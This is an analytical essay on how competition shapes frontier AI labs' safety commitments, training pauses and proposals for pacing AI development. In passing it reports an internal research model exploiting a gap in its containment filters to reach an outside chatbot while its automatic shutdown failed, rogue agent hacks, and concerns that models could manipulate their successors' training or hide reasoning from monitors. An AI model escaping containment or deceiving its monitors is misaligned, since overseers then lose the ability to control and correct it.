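The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that a safeguard on one model achieves less if a criminal can get the same help from another. But the least careful company could then set the standard for every company whose framework has such a clause, and each company that relaxed its requirements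 would be another rival that others could cite to justify relaxing theirs.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

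The industry list and Anthropic's own commitments can differ greatly. One threshold concerns AI that could replace all of the company's researchers, or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. For that threshold, the industry list includes a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and controls that would stop a company's own chief executive from misusing it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review.

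Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because governments had moved slowly and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, when METR later worked at the company, its estimates of how much AI progress had sped up fell on both sides of the policy's threshold of two.

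The competitive reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its influence. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

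According to the July version of the policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which one company pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. That may have been more honest than keeping a rule it expected to break. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still holds when pausing would hurt the company, and the revision removed that commitment.

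Anthropic has also adopted commitments that work in the opposite way to OpenAI's clause. They require it to follow the industry list when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This gives rivals a reason to be careful, since Anthropic would then have to be careful too. But Anthropic must be able to check what its rivals are doing, which will be difficult because the companies guard their training methods from one another.

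### The Preparedness team

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework, and its Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from its models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, so the dispute is largely about whether they still amount to one team.

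A critic could argue that nobody below the head of safety now has a full view of the safety work, and that OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public sale of shares. But engineers may never read a central team's warnings, and specialists who work beside the engineers may get more done.

The team's framework also remained in effect. In early August OpenAI slowed down after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The reorganisation is therefore poor evidence that competition had weakened OpenAI's safety work by that summer, though it made it harder for outsiders to know who was responsible.

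### What the pauses cost

In 2026 the companies made several decisions against their commercial interests. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its skill at breaking into computers, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales before it began selling a model of the same class to everyone in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders could confirm the restriction by trying to buy access, but the reason for it was harder to check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found that its practical advantage at discovering them was unclear.

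OpenAI's written framework required the company to slow work on Astra in August until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the finding.

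The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, even adding 20% to all of a company's computing would set it back by only about a month. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites outside estimates that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. These are modest sums for OpenAI, which suggests that a company can do a good deal of safety work and still compete.

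Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks began. Without a date, outsiders cannot tell a pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after incidents with its own agents. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

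OpenAI's second pause began in September, after an internal research model found a gap in the filters around its restricted environment and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It also decided to abandon the research model's training run and start again.

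Days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Constantin, OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Outsiders could see that a product had not been released, but not whether the training computers were idle. The failed shutdown makes the account of the pause more believable, because a company inventing a pause for publicity would probably have left it out.

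Unlike the summer's pauses, Anthropic's delay in November was not prompted by an incident, according to Amodei. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety and security work. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until its misuse classifiers had improved, and limited internal use of one model pending further tests.

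Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the time, though far from all of it.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether anybody could verify the pause. One wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic might also be able to confirm it. The company had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, so misleading investors about its training schedule could also bring legal trouble. These are reasons to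 believe the announcement, but they don't verify it, and they would be weaker for a private company without outside evaluators.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A model still exists if its developer decides not to release it. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies doubted their employers could safely release their strongest models. Both companies reportedly had systems far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders expected to fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

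Anthropic is right about that. The attack on Hugging Face and the September escape both came from OpenAI's internal work, and neither required a public release. A thief can also steal an internal model's weights, which is why Anthropic wanted better security before it trained the next one. Keeping a model off the market reduces misuse by the public, because criminals can't buy access to it, but the dangers that come from the model itself or from the people who run it remain.

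The internal model may also help to build its successor. Anthropic warns in its policy that systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate how later models are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. Staff would also have a model that nobody else had, and if a few employees misused it, fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

A ban on release alone would not end the race either. A company that could not sell its best model could still use it to speed up research, and might gain more from that than from sales. Its rivals would know less about how far ahead it was. In the race model, that secrecy can lower or raise the risk, depending on how hostile the rivals are to each other and how much skill matters. The secrecy would certainly make an agreement harder to check.

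### Which reasons survive

The argument about supervision still holds under competition, because the number of companies building a superintelligence doesn't affect whether people can judge its work. Competition makes the problem more urgent by leaving less time to solve it. It also weakens companies' resolve to wait for a solution, since each can say that a less careful company would go ahead.

The self-improvement argument also still holds, but acting on it alone puts a company at a particular disadvantage, because a company that keeps its best model out of its own research falls behind one that doesn't. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research into greater capabilities. Amodei recommends a law that would make everyone wait at least 60 days. The difference is a rare indication of how much competition limits the caution a company thinks it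 can take by itself.

Safeguards against misuse lose some, but not all, of their value when a rival offers the same help without them. If the rival's model is six months behind, the leader's refusal to help still gives defenders six months to prepare. This is a reason for OpenAI's clause to require proof that the risks have changed, and for outsiders to ask to see it.

Competition weakens the argument that companies should hurry because delay does harm. A company cannot consistently say that pausing alone would be pointless because others will build the technology anyway, and also that pausing would deprive patients of cures. If its rivals really would carry on, most of the cures would arrive nearly as soon without it. Competition also weakens the argument for releasing AI early to learn from it. The wish to sell is a reason to release early too, and outsiders have trouble telling which reason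 decided the date.

Competition helps limit the concentration of power. OpenAI says it gives people choice and helps prevent a few from gaining control. The race model leaves out this benefit. A single careful team would face no race, but nobody could challenge it.

Competition does the most damage to the argument for taking part. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by arguing that if a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's, stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI could make the same argument about itself, and at most one of the two can be right that it is the safer company. The belief also adds risk, even when everyone holds it sincerely. A company that thinks this way values a rival's victory at three-quarters of its own, which corresponds roughly to an enmity of 0.25 in the race model, where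 more enmity means more risk.

Outsiders can at least ask for evidence about the rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses in training, and neither stopped competing as a result. Those pauses lasted weeks, so they show little about whether a company could stop for a year.

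## Proposals for shared limits and a slower pace

A company that slows down alone falls behind, while its rivals remain as dangerous as before. If all the leading companies had to slow down together, each could take more care without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers' leaders and staff had converged on this reasoning by the summer of 2026.

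In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two companies deciding whether to race face this dilemma in the earlier example, where a company gains 12 by racing alone and each gains 10 if both are careful. Racing always gains a company 2 more than being careful. A penalty of more than 2 for racing is enough to make caution the better choice if racing is certain to be detected. If inspectors catch only one breach in five, the penalty has to be more than 10.

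If a developer that races alone gains only 8, developers need only trust each other not to race, and honest inspectors could provide that trust without any penalty for racing. A workable proposal therefore has to give developers reliable information about their rivals, and may also need to punish those that race.

### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The shortest and strictest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

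The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under a ban with that definition, a developer could still build a system that surpassed everyone at hacking and AI research, provided it was poor at enough other things. If that system then improved itself quickly, it might become superintelligent before anyone had tested it. An effective ban would have to set its limit below superintelligence, and the statement does not say how far below.

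The conditions for lifting the ban are vague too. Nobody has said what share of scientists would count as a consensus, or whether a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in parliament would show public support. This is forgivable in a statement of principle, and the brevity helped people with very different politics to sign it. The statement's main contribution is to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince others before going ahead.

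### The letter from the companies' own staff

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google.

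The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, meaning tools to slow it deliberately across the whole industry. One such tool might be a way to confirm that a data centre is not running a forbidden training job. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down, but they argue that the world may need the option to gain time, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

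OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman told reporters that it had helped shape the wording. Its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was cautious. OpenAI believed that "at some point in the future" AI research might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Some of its employees were blunter. Leo Gao compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

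Because the letter asked only for tools, people who thought a slowdown premature could still sign it if they wanted the means to carry one out. Companies could also sign without giving anything up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools themselves, before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for a slower pace now. By "pacing" he means letting training continue while giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so.

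His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

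Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The later steps depend on the evaluators, because a company that has promised to slow down needs a way to show its rivals that it has.

Amodei became convinced that a slower pace was urgent because of the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners were already calling for one, because models then showed too little dangerous behaviour for researchers to study.

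This is a good argument about laboratory research, but a slowdown has other uses. Amodei adds that more time would let the public deliberate about how to use AI. Legislators and engineers could also have spent 2023 working out how to inspect data centres and who should license evaluators, which didn't require experiments on a deceptive model. Three years later, nobody had built those tools, so more than a thousand AI employees had to ask for them.

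### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, barely addresses pace. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including controls inside each company, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

The accord is voluntary. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of Newsweek's coverage, President Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

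A company could keep every promise in the accord and still train models as fast as its chips allowed. An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, but those rules may be weak. The accord could still matter later. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, and auditors already working inside the companies could then check compliance with a real limit.

### Amodei's proposed law

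On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes the details of the proposal. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's commercial release, training or internal use. The power to block training and internal use is important because a company may never sell its most capable model.

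Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Under the plan, people harmed by a company's failure to take reasonable care could sue even if the company had complied with that law.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

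A waiting period delays research by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company trains a new model every 90 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the company loses 10 days per generation. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days per generation. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating research most, which makes the comparison with a control rod fair.

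*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total delay to superintelligence using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, a member of that group, used the same model to estimate the total delay to two earlier milestones.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
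|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. The two analyses also use the same model, so any mistakes in it would affect both. If they are roughly right, the wait would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. A one-year delay would require a wait of about six months after every AI model, if the line through Gould and Bostock's two results is extended.

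The real effect could be smaller, because Lifland assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement, while Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could train ten slightly better models in a row and argue that none was significantly better than the one before. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

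Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading that the wait for each generation would be 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. He supposes superintelligence might be six generations of Claude away, which would make the waits total 84 days. His criticism fits Anthropic's experiment better than the proposed law, which would also let the government block a dangerous model for as long as it remained dangerous.

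### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Faisal reports that the limits could loosen as human capabilities grow and confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. OpenAI justifies the limits partly by saying that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control.

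OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies are not left behind. In 2023, its leaders suggested limiting how much AI capability could grow each year. The new limit would apply to the gap between AI and human capability. This turns a definition of superintelligence into a rule, which needs to specify which people AI is compared with, on which tasks, and how large the gap may be.

OpenAI does not say which "people" it is comparing AI with. If it means the best individual specialists, existing AI already surpasses them in parts of mathematics, and a strict limit might forbid systems that are on sale. If it means tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, the standard Genewein and colleagues use, developers could build something far more capable than any person before the limit had any effect. OpenAI's earlier descriptions do not make clear which it means, since one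 compared AI with experts and another with the smartest humans using AI.

Which tasks a limit should cover is also unresolved. A limit on average ability would allow a system with superhuman hacking skills if it were weak enough at other tasks. A limit on each task separately would block a harmless system that is superhuman only at proving theorems. A narrower rule could cover only abilities that affect whether people can control a system, such as deception, computer intrusion and AI research, but it would no longer be a limit on how "smart" the system is.

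Letting the limit rise with human ability causes a subtler problem, because people become more capable by using AI. Suppose, for simplicity, that one scale measures ability, unaided people score 100, and AI may be at most twice as capable as people. If people also gain a share b of the AI's score by using it, the rule is:

A ≤ 2 × (100 + b × A)

Here A is the AI's score. Solving for A gives the highest score the rule allows.

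| Share of AI's ability that people gain by using it (b) | Highest permitted AI score |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A quarter | 400 |
| Two-fifths | 1,000 |
| Half or more | No limit |

Once people gain half of the AI's ability, every improvement in AI raises the limit at least as much as it raises the AI's ability. The rule would then forbid nothing, and a developer could loosen it further by selling better tools. Measuring people's ability without AI, or with the tools of a fixed year, would prevent this. But OpenAI wants the limit to reflect growing human ability, and people can supervise more with good tools.

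A better solution is to count only the gains that help people supervise AI. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract in a language she cannot read becomes more productive but no better at spotting dangerous clauses. A second tool that reliably showed her those clauses would help her check the first tool's work. Only the second gain is a reason to allow more capable AI. Evaluators could measure it by planting faults in an AI system's work and counting how many of the faults people found with their tools.

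OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure, but perplexity is not scaled to human ability, so no score means "twice as smart as people". In practice, a developer would have to set the limit by what earlier models could do. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two reference points. OpenAI's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. A usable rule might forbid going below some lower figure until monitoring had improved, though it would not refer to human ability.

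The most promising part of the proposal is that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to the real concern than any comparison of intelligence, because a model that is modestly better than people but hides its reasoning is more dangerous than a much better one whose reasoning they can follow. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki's plan would make developers wait at the first threshold until their monitoring reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI has not yet said what the milestone is.

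A defender could reply that this is only a starting point, and that OpenAI was right not to choose the number. Constantin reports that the company wants society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If Altman had named a figure, critics would have accused him of picking one that suited OpenAI. But the company could have proposed a method for choosing the number, or promised to stop at a provisional limit.

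### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who decides | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Any development of superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by an unspecified method | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow automated AI research | The US government and other countries | Depends on the tools | Nothing to breach |
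| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace of progress in capabilities | Developers and democratic governments, then other governments | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Neither capability nor pace | Each company | Auditors and company boards | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Dangerous training, use and releases; early use of new models in AI research | Congress and a federal agency | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block a model |
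| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Early use of its own new models in capability research | Anthropic | Its embedded evaluators could | Damage to its reputation |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | AI's ability relative to people | Society, by an unspecified method | Not specified | Not specified |

### Is slowing down in one country enough?

The AI Futures Project supports embedded evaluators and waiting periods but thinks Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States leads China by much less than that. If the United States were nine months ahead and spent three extra years on safety while China carried on, it would finish 27 months behind. A long slowdown therefore needs an international agreement.

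The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

Amodei rejects a pause, and he differs from its supporters mainly over how long alignment will take. He believes an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, much of that research might be done while the United States is still ahead, especially if export controls lengthened its lead. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. Nobody has a reliable estimate, but models' written reasoning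 is becoming less useful for monitoring them, which is evidence that alignment will take longer than Amodei believes.

They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block models but expects unavoidable disputes about whether a given model is too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Inspectors can count chips with less dispute, but a cap on chips does not account for gains from better algorithms, so somebody would have to keep lowering it.

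### Would China take the lead?

Some American officials and developers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead in AI. Axios notes that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights have been catching up with American ones. According to Fortune (2026), Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on frontier AI in May 2026 because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to obstruct the country's lead over China. He later signed a version that relied on voluntary cooperation.

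The objection is strong against a long slowdown by one country but much weaker against a short one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would mean losing about four months. Someone who thinks that being first decides everything could accept that loss with a lead of a year, but would consider it disastrous with a lead of three months.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter controls on advanced chips. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese developers depend on American models in this way, slower American progress would also slow them a little.

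Restricting China's access to chips may make it harder to get China's cooperation. Chinese officials could reasonably see a slowdown that preserves America's lead as a plan to keep them in second place. But a government that is already catching up may have little reason to accept limits without pressure. Amodei welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. Sharing information about accidents is much easier than verifying that a secret laboratory has stopped work, but verification would need similar channels.

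### Rules written by the companies they bind

Most of these proposals come from people who would have to obey them, and the companies have an interest in the details. The Rupture Brief objects that developers are drafting their own limit, using a score that each measures on its own private code. Rules can also protect established companies. If testing costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A freeze on new capabilities would also keep the current leaders ahead.

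Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to suit the company it regulates. Parts of his plan are hard to explain that way. A company seeking protection would probably want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, but Amodei opposes both. The waiting period would also most disadvantage the developer with the best model, since others could catch up while it waits. The parts of the plan that cost every developer the same amount deserve more suspicion, because a large company can afford them more easily.

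The developers' disagreement about measures gives outsiders some protection. OpenAI proposed a limit based on perplexity, and within two weeks Anthropic published evidence that such a limit could push companies towards riskier kinds of training. Neither company is neutral, but each has the knowledge and the motive to find faults in the other's plan. Outsiders lose that protection where the companies' interests coincide, for example in keeping smaller competitors out.

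### Competition law

Even sincere developers may not be legally free to agree on limits. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves break this law, even if they plan to use the extra time to bake better bread. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look similar to a court, since customers would wait longer and have less choice.

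Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The simplest solution is a law requiring the slowdown, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. A government could also approve and supervise a specific agreement. Companies have more freedom to share safety research or adopt common tests than to agree on release dates.

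Each company can also act alone and hope that others follow, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait. This is legally safer, but rivals can decline to follow, so the original problem remains. Competition law therefore gives developers a good reason to ask for legislation, though they can also use it as an excuse for doing little until they get it. The law does not stop a company from committing itself to a specific number or letting outsiders check its compliance.

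### Limits that nobody can enforce

The writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's proposal, called it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". He is right about the proposal as it stands. It has no initial limit, no inspector and no penalty, so no company could break it. The same is true of the staff letter, though the staff asked only for the means to set limits.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a limit that an employee or an evaluator could tell if the company broke. But the wait is short, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time. In the two-company example, it is like a promise to be careful with no penalty for breaking it. That could be enough if rivals trusted the promise and preferred to be careful themselves, but not if a company would gain most by racing while the other was careful.

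Only Amodei's proposed law includes both inspection and a power to stop a company that breaks the rules. It is still an outline, and passing it would mean persuading politicians to slow an industry on which many of their voters' savings depend. Axios estimates that companies tied to expectations about AI make up about 40% of the American stock market. The developers could make the law more credible by accepting its terms early, which would mean publishing a limit, waiting the full 60 days and leaving evaluators free to announce a breach. Each step would put them at a disadvantage while their rivals remained free to refuse.
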